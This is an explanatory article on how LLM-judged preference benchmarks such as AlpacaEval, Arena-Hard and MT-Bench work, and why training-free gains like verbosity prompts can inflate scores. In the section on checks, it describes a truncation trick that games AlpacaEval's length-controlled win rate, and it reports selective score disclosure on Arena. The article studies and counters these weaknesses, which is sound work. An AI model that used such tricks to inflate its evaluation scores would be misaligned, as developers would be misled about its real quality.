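# What training-free score gains reveal about alignment benchmarks

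## How preference benchmarks work and why a free gain is informative

A preference benchmark scores a language model by how often a judge prefers its answers, or by the marks the judge gives them. The judge is either a person or another language model. Developers use these benchmarks for requests with no single right answer, such as drafting a travel post or explaining inflation to a child. They often report the scores as evidence of alignment, which in this literature mostly means following instructions and giving people answers they like.

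Since 2023, researchers have found several simple ways to raise preference benchmark scores without further training. They can ask a model for longer answers, put a fixed prompt before every question, do arithmetic on the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), or change the rule that picks its next word or final answer. A training-free intervention is any change to the prompt, weights, decoding or output that needs no new data or further training. When the score rises afterwards, the answers may have improved, or the benchmark may have measurement slack, meaning that its score can change while the quality of the answers stays the same. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how the scores are produced.

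### Scoring an answer that has no answer key

A program can grade a multiple-choice test but cannot easily grade an essay, and older metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text do badly on open questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a strong language model as the judge. The judge either picks the better of two answers or marks a single answer. Single marks require fewer judgments when there are many models to compare, but they can miss small differences and they shift more when the judge model changes.

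MT-Bench, from the same paper, grades each answer on its own. It has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. In one, the model must write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the 160 marks.

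To see whether such a judge could stand in for people, Zheng and colleagues had 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of first-turn votes, and two humans agreed with each other on 81%. These averages include pairs of very unequal models, though. Agreement was near 100% when one model was much stronger and fell to about 70% when the two were close. A model with a new prompt is usually close to the same model without it.

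AlpacaEval 2.0 works by comparison. Its 805 instructions represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. For each instruction the tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both write an answer. GPT-4 Turbo then acts as judge and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate of a model *m* over a baseline *b* as

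win rate(*m*, *b*) = 100 × E[*f*(*z_m*, *z_b*, *x*)],

where *x* is an instruction, *z_m* and *z_b* are the two answers, *f* is the judge's probability, and E is the average over instructions. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into one of 70%. The benchmark randomizes the order of the two answers. Its designers originally left length and style alone, because people had shown similar leanings on the data they analysed. Later they added a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

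Arena-Hard-Auto has fewer and harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from real users and grouped them into about 4,000 topics. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, then kept two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, 500 prompts in total. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4, on a five-point scale. It does this twice for each prompt, with the positions of the two answers swapped the second time.

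Those user prompts came from Chatbot Arena, the only one of the four benchmarks in which people judge the answers. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena voting, explains that the visitor then picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both answers, and sees the models' names only after voting, so reputation cannot sway the vote.

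Votes on thousands of different pairings then have to become one ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model *m* a strength ξ_m and sets the probability that *m* beats *m′* at

P(*m* beats *m′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m)).

The published ratings are the strengths that fit the votes best, stretched onto a scale like the one chess players use.

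Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is still active in 2026 and reports more than 5 million users a month. On 22 November, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). MT-Bench is now used mainly to test judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 judge models on its human-labelled comparisons and found it too coarse to separate the good ones. In November 2025, *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) still called AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard widely used, and treated Arena's rankings as the gold standard. The original baselines of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard date from 2023, so a leading model of 2026 would probably beat them on nearly every prompt. Both benchmarks remain useful for smaller open models, the kind used in most research on training-free gains.

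The automatic benchmarks gained credibility by ranking models much as Arena does. Across 20 models, Arena-Hard-Auto's order correlated with Arena's at 0.93 (1 would be the same order). This is good evidence that the benchmark can compare different models, but weaker evidence that it can compare two versions of one model. A judge that strongly favors bulleted lists, for example, can still rank 20 models correctly if the better models also write more lists. An intervention that only adds lists could then raise a model's score without improving its answers.

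### How the tested models acquire their manner

Most models on these leaderboards went through three stages of training. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on example requests with good answers. The model saved at this point, called the SFT checkpoint, already behaves like an assistant.

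Preference training comes next. It uses comparisons, each recording which of two answers a person or a model judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a number. They fit it so that the difference between two answers' numbers predicts which one the judge preferred, usually with the same logistic formula that Arena applies to whole models. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT checkpoint. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint.

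So preference training and preference benchmarks rely on the same kind of judgment. If judges like long answers with headings, training pushes a model towards them, and the benchmark then scores it higher for them. Dubois and colleagues found some evidence of this when they corrected AlpacaEval for length, because the models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF. An intervention that pushes a model further in the direction of its preference training, or that uses a reward model to choose among its answers, may therefore also add more of whatever the judges liked, good or bad.

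### How much of a gain could be chance

Every win rate comes from a finite list of prompts, and a different list would give a different win rate. A verdict on one prompt lies between 0 and 1, so if the true win rate is *p*, the standard error over *n* prompts is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 805 prompts, this bound is 1.8 percentage points at a win rate of 50%, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either side, and 1.4 points at a win rate of 20%. For Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, it is about 2.2 points at a win rate near 50%. Judging each prompt in both orders makes the verdicts more stable but doesn't add any prompts.

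Comparing two versions of one model needs its own calculation. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √2 times 1.8, or 2.5 points, and a gain of 2.5 points would mean very little. But both versions answer the same 805 instructions, and most verdicts will not change. Suppose 80 do, with the new version gaining 50 and losing 30. The net gain is 20 out of 805, or 2.5 points, but the standard error is roughly √80/805, or 1.1 points, so the gain is more than twice its standard error. Readers can't calculate this standard error from the two win rates alone, because it depends on how many verdicts changed.

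On Arena, a rating's margin of error shrinks as votes accumulate. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the standings by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a margin of ±10 points after 4,262 votes, while Claude Opus 4.6 has a margin of ±3 after 84,188. Gemini 4 Carbon led the second-place model by 7 points, which is within its margin and corresponds to winning about 51% of decided votes on the Elo scale used in chess.

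These error bars measure only the chance variation from sampling prompts or voters. If the judge rewarded the wrong thing, a score can be consistently too high or too low and still have a very small error bar.

### Four explanations for a free gain

A model's score usually rises because the model was trained on new data or trained further on old data. A training-free intervention rules out both causes, which makes it a useful way to probe the benchmark. Four explanations remain, and more than one can contribute to the same gain. The intervention may have brought out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. The judge may be rewarding a surface feature, such as length, lists, bold type or tone, which can change while the substance stays the same. Someone may have tried many settings and reported the best. Or the judge may have malfunctioned and given a verdict that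 does not reflect a preference between the answers.

A free gain can reflect a real improvement, as Zheng and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 as a judge show. They gave it pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With the default prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 6 when the prompt told it to work out its own solution before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and was then shown that solution as a reference. GPT-4 could already solve problems that it was grading incorrectly because the answers it was shown misled it, and a better procedure let it use that ability without retraining. Twenty trials is a small number, but the right answers were known, so the improvement can't be attributed to a judge's taste.

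Evidence for elicitation would look the same, with the gain transferring to an independent test, preferably one with an answer key. The same paper also reports a gain that mostly did not transfer. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on about 3,000 selected conversations and, separately, on a collection about 77 times larger. The two versions scored almost the same on MT-Bench, 5.95 and 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they scored 37.3 and 47.1, against 35.2 for the base model. The small set of good examples had taught the model a style that GPT-4 rated highly, but hardly any of what MMLU measures.

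Failure to transfer suggests that a gain is empty but doesn't prove it. The base model scored 2.74 on MT-Bench largely because base models are bad at holding a conversation, and the fine-tuned model is better for that purpose. A transfer test has to measure something the intervention could reasonably have improved.

The natural way to check for the effect of surface features is to compare answers of equal length, or more broadly of equal style. Li and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer in more detail, and its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. That gain is nearly three standard errors even if the two versions are treated as independent, so chance is a poor explanation. They then refitted the scores with terms for length, headings, bold type and lists to estimate how the two versions would compare if their answers were alike in style.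 The gain disappeared, with the detailed version scoring 39.8 and the plain one 41.7.

Correcting for length can also remove too much, because longer answers sometimes earn credit for a step or a warning that the shorter ones lack. A cleaner experiment changes an answer's presentation and keeps its content fixed. Zheng and colleagues did this by padding answers with reworded copies of their own lists. Two of their three judge models nearly always preferred the padded answers, while GPT-4 rarely did.

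Judge malfunction is easiest to see when the two answers swap places. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs in both orders, and its verdict changed with the order on 58.3% of the AlpacaEval instances and 50.7% of the Arena-Hard instances. They suspect that in many of these cases the answers were too similar to separate, or the judge was guessing. Human voters show order bias too. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) recorded a bias towards the answer on the left in one new kind of vote, along with a correction for it. Order bias does little to create a gain, though, because when each answer appears in each position equally often, the flips mostly cancel and pull the score towards 50%. A malfunction can inflate a score only if the intervention itself triggers it, for instance by adding text that the judge mistakes for part of its own instructions.

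Using a judge from another developer will expose many such failures, and blind human votes will expose more. If people don't share the automatic judge's new preference, something is wrong with the judge. If they do, a malfunction is unlikely, but the gain could well come from a surface feature such as tidy formatting, which people also like. Dubois and colleagues, who use Arena as their standard, concede that its voters may favor surface features over qualities that are harder to check, like factual accuracy.

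The answers themselves don't show whether researchers tried many settings and reported the best, so readers have to check how the experiment was run. If ten settings are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard error of 1.8 points, the highest score will on average be 2.7 points above the level they all share. A paper that reports only that score can show a gain that is due to chance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented something similar on Arena, where some developers tested variants privately and disclosed scores selectively. To correct for this, researchers can give the unmodified model as many tries at its own prompt and sampling settings as the modified one, then compare the best version of each on prompts that weren't used to choose them. If the modified model still scores higher, the gain is unlikely to be due to luck, though it could still be due to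 the length of its answers.

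## Asking for longer answers, and the length-controlled win rate

The simplest training-free intervention is a sentence that asks the model to write more. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues tried it on six models. Each model answered AlpacaEval's 805 instructions three times: once as usual, once with the request "Answer with as much detail as possible", and once with a request to be as concise as possible without omitting anything necessary. The judge and the baseline's answers stayed the same. The table shows each model's win rate in percent under the three prompts, first raw and then corrected for length.

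| Model | Raw, usual | Raw, detailed | Raw, concise | Corrected, usual | Corrected, detailed | Corrected, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 64.3 | 22.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 24.6 | 13.7 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 23.2 | 9.4 | 30.2 | 33.8 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 9.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 15.8 |
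| Alpaca 7B | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 4.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo is also the baseline, so its row compares the model with itself. It beat its own usual answers 64.3% of the time when asked for detail, but only 22.9% when asked to be brief. The lower score would have put the strongest model on the March 2024 leaderboard below at least eight others. Weaker models could also move up the leaderboard when asked for detail. Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, rose from 15.7% to 24.4%, passing a version of GPT-4 that scored 23.6% without such a prompt.

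Chance can't account for this. Claude 2.1's gain is more than four standard errors even if the two runs are treated as independent, and the experiment used one fixed prompt in each direction, which left little room to pick a lucky setting. The detailed answers may have been better, the judge may have favored their length, or both. Nobody checked the detailed answers for accuracy or showed them to human raters. The evidence on this question is in the right half of the table, which shows the length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval's default score since March 2024. Researchers still report it beside the raw rate, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does.

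Length control narrows the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Even when prompted to be concise, GPT-4 Turbo stays ahead of the leaderboard's runner-up, Claude 3 Opus, which scores 40.4%. Claude 2.1's corrected rate varies more, still moving by 12 points depending on the prompt.

### How the correction works

We can't directly observe how the judge would have voted on answers of equal length, but the difference in length varies between instructions, so we can check whether the votes vary with it. Suppose a model wins 65% of the comparisons in which its answer is longer than the baseline's and 35% of those in which it is shorter by the same amount. Length then accounts for the whole pattern, whereas it would account for none of it if the model won 65% in both cases.

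Dubois and colleagues turn this reasoning into a logistic regression. It uses the same function as Arena's ratings, logistic(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), which turns zero into 50%. Their formula for the probability that the judge prefers model *m* to baseline *b* on instruction *x* adds three terms inside that function:

P(*m* preferred) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(*d*/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x].

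The model term, θ_m − θ_b, measures how much the judge favors one model over the other after accounting for the other two terms. Of the three terms, it comes closest to measuring a difference in quality.

In the length term, *d* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. Each model has its own coefficient φ, which gives the strength of the length effect. Tanh rises steeply around zero and then levels off, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three. The formula therefore assumes that a somewhat longer answer can gain a lot, but that doubling an already very long answer gains almost nothing.

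The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ difference sets how strongly the tested model's results depend on that difficulty. This term mainly makes the estimates more precise.

Fitting takes two steps. A joint regression over all 120-plus models on the leaderboard first estimates the difficulty of each instruction. A separate regression for each model then keeps those difficulties fixed and estimates the model's three coefficients from its 805 verdicts. Because each model has a separate regression, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

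To get the corrected rate, one sets *d* to zero, which removes the length term, and averages what is left over all instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × E[logistic((θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)].

Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 0.8, and we ignore the instruction term. If the tested model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, and the raw win rate is logistic(0.61), or about 65%. Without the length term, the rate is logistic(0), or 50%. If the tested model is slightly better, with a model term of 0.2, the raw rate is 69% and the length-controlled rate is 55%.

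The result still behaves like a win rate, because every term in the formula changes sign when the two models swap places. In causal inference terms, the correction estimates a controlled direct effect. The choice of model affects the verdict directly, through the answer's content, and indirectly, through the answer's length, which is the mediator. Holding length fixed leaves only the direct effect.

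### The surviving share

Dividing the gain in length-controlled win rate by the gain in raw win rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain is not due to length. When GPT-4 Turbo is asked for detail, its length-controlled win rate rises by 1.6 points and its raw win rate by 14.3, so the estimate is 11%. For Claude 2.1, the gains are 5.0 and 8.7 points, and the estimate is 57%.

The index is erratic across the other models. The share is 49% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, it is negative because the corrected rate fell by half a point while the raw rate rose by 6.3. For Alpaca 7B it is 300%, because the raw rate rose by 0.3 points and the corrected rate by 0.9. A share above 100% is meaningless as a fraction, and this one results mostly from dividing by a very small number.

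Percentages also distort the index, because the same shift inside the logistic function moves a rate of 25% by more points than a rate of 15%. The correction raises the scores of models that write less than the baseline, so their raw and corrected gains start from different rates. Claude 2.1's usual answers, for example, score 15.7% raw and 25.3% corrected. Log-odds, the scale on which the regression adds its terms, avoid this problem. In log-odds, Claude 2.1's share drops from 57% to about 45% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 75% to about 44%, while GPT-4 Turbo's stays at 11%. The percentage scale therefore caused much of the apparent disagreement between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

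Sampling error also makes these shares uncertain. If the corrected gain has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is plausible for 805 instructions, Claude 2.1's share could be between about 24% and 91%, and GPT-4 Turbo's could easily be zero.

The part of the gain that survives length control may not reflect quality either. The model term captures anything the judge likes that doesn't vary with length, including headings, lists and a confident tone. When Li and colleagues corrected for formatting as well as length, the nine-point gain of their detail-prompted Llama model disappeared. The same correction might also have eliminated Claude 2.1's five-point gain.

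### Checks on the corrected score

Dubois and colleagues measured how far prompting can push a score by taking the standard deviation of each model's three win rates relative to their size. On average, this spread fell from 25% for raw rates to 10% for corrected ones. AlpacaEval's documentation gives about 21% and 6%, so the size of the improvement depends on the calculation. The reduction also varied by model. Mixtral's corrected rate barely moved, while Alpaca 7B's varied as much, proportionally, as its raw rate.

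They also compared the score with Chatbot Arena, because a score could resist prompting and still be a poor guide to what people prefer. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Models that write briefly moved up. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places, while one fine-tuned Mistral model, averaging 2,616 characters, fell eight. The improvement in correlation is encouraging but uncertain, since a bootstrap test gave a *p*-value of 0.07. The correlation also concerns the order of different models, not of one model under two prompts.

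Correcting the win rate for length allows a kind of cheating that doesn't work on the raw score. Someone could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that are clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lose and the full-length ones win, so a naive regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%.

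Their defense is regularization, a penalty on large values of φ. With the penalty, the fit attributes poor results to the model term first and uses the length term only for what remains. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2% and had no perceptible effect on entries that weren't manipulated. The score is still 8.5 points too high, but the trick is of little practical use because every GPT-4 version on the leaderboard scored at least 30% with unmodified answers.

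Some of the benchmark's users had proposed two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate is the simple average of the win rate on instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and the win rate on those where it wrote less. A length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues ran the same tests on both.

| Score | Spread across prompts | Rank correlation with Arena | Points gained by truncation |
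|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The length-balanced rate is easy to cheat because a handful of answers can make up half of the score. If only a dozen intact answers are longer than the baseline's and nearly all of them win, the total approaches 50% however bad the other 793 are. Even without cheating, the rate is noisy for a model whose answers are rarely shorter than the baseline's. The length-normalized rate does surprisingly well and resists truncation better than the regression. But it is no longer a win rate, so a model's score and the baseline's need not add up to 100%. On these numbers, the regression is the best of the three, but only modestly better than normalization.

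### Models that never write short answers

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones, so it needs both. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) writes it as p(*M* = *m* | *X* = *x*, *W*) > 0, where *X* is the treatment, *M* the mediator and *W* the background variables. On AlpacaEval, every model must therefore have some chance of producing every difference in length on every kind of instruction. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) objects that the benchmark never checks this.

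If all of a model's answers are at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh function in the formula always gives a value between 0.96 and 1. The length term is then practically constant, so the regression can't separate it from the model term. For example, a raw win rate of 65% fits a model term of 0.62 with no length effect, which gives a corrected rate of 65%, but it fits equally well with a model term of zero and a φ of about 0.63, which gives a corrected rate of 50%.

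In practice the penalty on φ will tend to favor a small length effect, so a model that always writes more than the baseline keeps too much of its advantage, and one that always writes less keeps too much of its disadvantage. The penalty guards against truncation but makes this problem worse. Prompts like those in the table tend to create the problem because they lengthen or shorten answers in general. Part of the 8.1 points that GPT-4 Turbo still loses when asked to be concise could come from an incomplete correction, although the concise answers may also have left out something useful.

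D'Oosterlinck and colleagues came across the problem in their own results. They had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in 20 ways. One version learned by imitating answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, and its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points, the second-largest gain of the 20. On MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, its best checkpoint gained 2.45 points on one version of the test and 5.05 on another. A different training run raised the length-controlled win rate by less, 5.08 points, but gained 7.65 and 5.95 points on MixEval-Hard, with only 520 extra characters per answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that the first model rarely wrote answers as short as the baseline's and that its length-controlled win rate was too high.

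The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Three other runs lengthened answers by more than 6,000 characters, and their length-controlled rates changed by −22.29, −0.47 and +1.87 points, so extreme length doesn't guarantee a high corrected score. The suspect model had also learned from GPT-4 Turbo, which is AlpacaEval's judge, and could have picked up other habits that this judge scores highly. Questions with a known answer may not measure improvements in how a model explains things. A plot of the length differences for the suspect model would have been more informative than the comparison of benchmarks.

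Their suggested remedy is to prompt each model for shorter and longer answers, so that the regression includes both. The six models in the verbosity experiment have already produced such answers. One could pool each model's three sets and fit a single length effect, which would probably satisfy positivity. But this assumes that the prompt changes only length. If the concise prompt makes a model drop a necessary step, the regression will attribute the harm to length and remove it.

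The regression can misestimate the effect of length even when a model gives a good mix of long and short answers. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of how well language models handle statistical pitfalls, includes one called mediator–outcome confounding, in which a third factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. Knowledge of the topic could easily be such a factor here. A model with a lot of knowledge about volcanoes and little about tax law may write long, good answers on volcanoes and short, poor ones on tax. A judge who cares only about substance will then prefer the long answers, so φ will be positive and the correction will remove credit for real quality. The instruction term doesn't prevent this, because it measures how difficult each instruction is for the baseline, not how much knowledge the tested model has of the topic.

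There is some evidence that this matters. *RATE* (2024) used a language model to rewrite texts so that only one attribute changed, then compared the scores that reward models gave to the versions. The resulting estimates differed substantially from those based on simple comparisons between existing texts, and the paper concluded that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artifact of the simple method. AlpacaEval's judge is GPT-4 Turbo, not a reward model, so this doesn't show that the judge's length bias is an artifact too. The objection also doesn't apply to the raw effect of the verbosity prompts, since the researchers changed the prompt themselves and kept the questions fixed. It applies only to how that effect is divided between length and everything else. A lack of short answers tends to make the correction remove too little of a long-winded model's gain, while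 confounding like that in the volcano example makes it remove too much. Both errors can affect the same corrected score.

### Length as part of quality

Even a perfect estimate of the length-controlled win rate would only show how often a model would win if the answers were equally long, but a longer answer is sometimes better because it is longer. A reader who asks how to fix a leaking tap may need a fifth step that a shorter answer leaves out.

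People tend to prefer longer answers. In the human comparisons collected for the original AlpacaEval, raters chose the longer answer in 64% of the pairs that differed by more than 30 characters, while the GPT-4 judge of the time chose it in 68%. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority of raters 62.2% of the time, only slightly less often than a single human rater did (65.7%). If the benchmark should measure human preference, correcting for length takes out a large part of that preference.

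The maintainers reply that this probably reflects their raters more than people in general. The labels came from 16 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who seemed to favor length and lists over factual accuracy. The correction also raised the correlation with Arena, which supports the maintainers because Arena's ranking comes from a much larger group of human voters. This support is limited because Arena's voters also have style preferences, and Arena has since added style terms to its own regression on their votes.

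Dubois and colleagues also defend the correction on grounds that don't depend on what raters like. They argue that most people read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, and that a score that depends heavily on the prompt ranks something else. They list equal length among their simplifying assumptions. On this view, the corrected rate is the right number for choosing between two models whose verbosity one can adjust afterwards. It is less suitable for deciding whether to adopt the detailed prompt, because users of that prompt would receive the longer answers and whatever value the extra text has for them.

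The value of extra text depends on what it contains. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated padding from real additions and found that all five of its judge models could recognize a more complete answer, though some of them also rewarded filler. But the length term discounts a useful warning as heavily as a repeated sentence of the same length.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) goes further and argues that many requests have no right length at all. Someone who asks for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff may want a few sentences on a phone or several pages on a laptop, and you can't tell which from the request. The paper's team, from Meta and New York University, tested the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval with a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that they had trained to obey word limits. This one model's win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the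 limits they gave it. At the best setting, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a considerably stronger commercial model.

They present this as evidence that the corrected score is still open to manipulation. But a very tight limit may also produce worse answers, in which case the score should fall. The same ambiguity applies to Claude 2.1's 12-point range. If the prompts changed only the length of the answers and the correction were exact, each model would have the same corrected rate under all three prompts. Most of the models don't, so either the prompts changed the substance of the answers or the correction is incomplete, and we can't tell which from the win rates alone.

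Their own solution is to state the desired length in the question. For each AlpacaEval instruction, they take answers from three strong models and use the shortest as the baseline and its length as the word limit. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and the usual judge compares the rest with the baseline. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49.3% of the instructions and won 29.2% of its comparisons. Llama-3-70B-Instruct broke it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. Another paper, *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024), keeps the original questions and matches the length of the reference answers instead.

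That ranking mixes answer quality with compliance with a word limit, and an excellent answer that runs one word over scores nothing. But the limit specifies how long an answer may be, which the original questions don't. A model can use all the words allowed, and a prompt that makes it exceed the limit will make it lose comparisons.

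## A prompt that asks for detail, relevance and logic

Dubois and colleagues' verbosity prompts asked only for more or less detail. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt that was also meant to improve the answers. In three sentences, it tells the model that it is an expert assistant, asks for "a richly detailed response", requires every part to be relevant and logical, and asks for accuracy and depth. Adding this prompt raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.00% to 70.16%. GPT-4 here is the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also AlpacaEval's baseline and judge, so the model was judging its answers with the prompt against its answers without it.

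| Model | AlpacaEval, plain | AlpacaEval, with prompt | Average gain over six instruction sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.0 | 70.2 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.3 | 56.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 28.3 | 48.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5 | 29.9 | 23.4 |

GPT-4's gain is about 12 standard errors, so luck is not a serious explanation. But the six instruction sets are not fully independent, because 488 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from three of the others (Self-Instruct, Vicuna and Koala). Only LIMA and WizardLM are separate, and GPT-4 gained 15.8 and 13.8 points on them.

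### Desirability and information mass

The prompt is based on a theory about what judges reward. Hu and colleagues split an answer's perceived quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. In an earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, quality was proportional to the sum of the two, but in the final version it is an unspecified function of both.

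The measure of information mass is conditional entropy,

H(*Z* | *X*) = H(*X*, *Z*) − H(*X*),

where *X* is the instruction and *Z* the answer. To calculate it, one turns each text into a vector of numbers and forms a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the vectors vary together. The entropy is −tr(Σ log Σ). It is low if the vectors vary in only a few directions and high if they spread over many. Subtracting H(*X*) is supposed to leave what the answer adds to the question. Confusingly, another appendix of the same paper describes a different calculation, in which a language model's average uncertainty about each next token serves as the measure. Neither version can tell a true detail from an invented one.

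If desirability is defined as the probability that the judge accepts an answer, the claim that desirable answers win more often is close to true by definition. The theory is more useful as a guide to experiments than as an explanation.

### Copied, illogical and concise answers

To test the two parts separately, the team had GPT-4 answer the same questions under several instructions and compared the results with its ordinary answers. To change only desirability, they constrained the word count and regenerated answers until the entropy roughly matched that of the originals. For one version, they pasted the original answer three times. These are the AlpacaEval results, with GPT-4 as judge.

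| Version of the answer | Win rate (%) | Information mass |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 66.3 | 0.61 |
| Logical | 57.1 | 0.57 |
| Relevant | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Original | 50.0 | 0.57 |
| Concise | 16.0 | 0.48 |
| Copied three times | 13.0 | 0.57 |
| Inconsistent | 10.6 | 0.56 |
| Verbose, with irrelevant details | 9.3 | 0.58 |
| Biased | 7.8 | 0.58 |
| Toxic | 4.2 | 0.57 |
| Illogical | 3.0 | 0.57 |

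Copying triples an answer's length without adding information, and it loses 87% of the comparisons. Answers full of trivia and tangents do even worse. So this judge doesn't reward length alone, and a developer couldn't get the 20 points with obvious padding. These results also make the gain from the detailed prompt seem more legitimate, since whatever the model adds when asked for detail must at least look like content.

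But an answer pasted three times is an obvious mistake, and the judge may be penalizing that. The experiment is weak evidence about subtler padding, like a closing paragraph that restates the answer or an unnecessary caveat. Comparing concise and detailed answers doesn't settle this either, because the longer answers also contained more information. The concise answers averaged 112 words, the originals 373 and the detailed ones 488.

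The penalty for copying also depends on the judge. The copied answers won 24.6% of the time with Llama 3 70B as judge and 46.7% with the smaller Llama 3 8B. Hu and colleagues conclude that weaker judges have a stronger length bias. But length bias alone should also have made the small judge choose the detailed answers more often, and it chose them only 58.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4. It seems more likely that the small judge is bad at penalizing defects in general, since it also chose toxic answers 29.4% of the time.

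### AdapAlpaca

The length-controlled win rate only estimates how answers of equal length would compare. Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length directly. They had GPT-4 answer all 805 instructions five times, each time within a different word range: 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000. The benchmark then compares each tested answer with the GPT-4 answer in the same range.

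Against AlpacaEval's usual baseline, the 600–800-word references won 71.2% of the time, a point more than responses to the prompt designed to enhance quality. Yet the instruction used to produce these references specified a word range and mentioned neither relevance nor logic. The win rate did not keep rising with length, as the 800–1,000-word references won only 67.0% of the time despite their even higher information mass.

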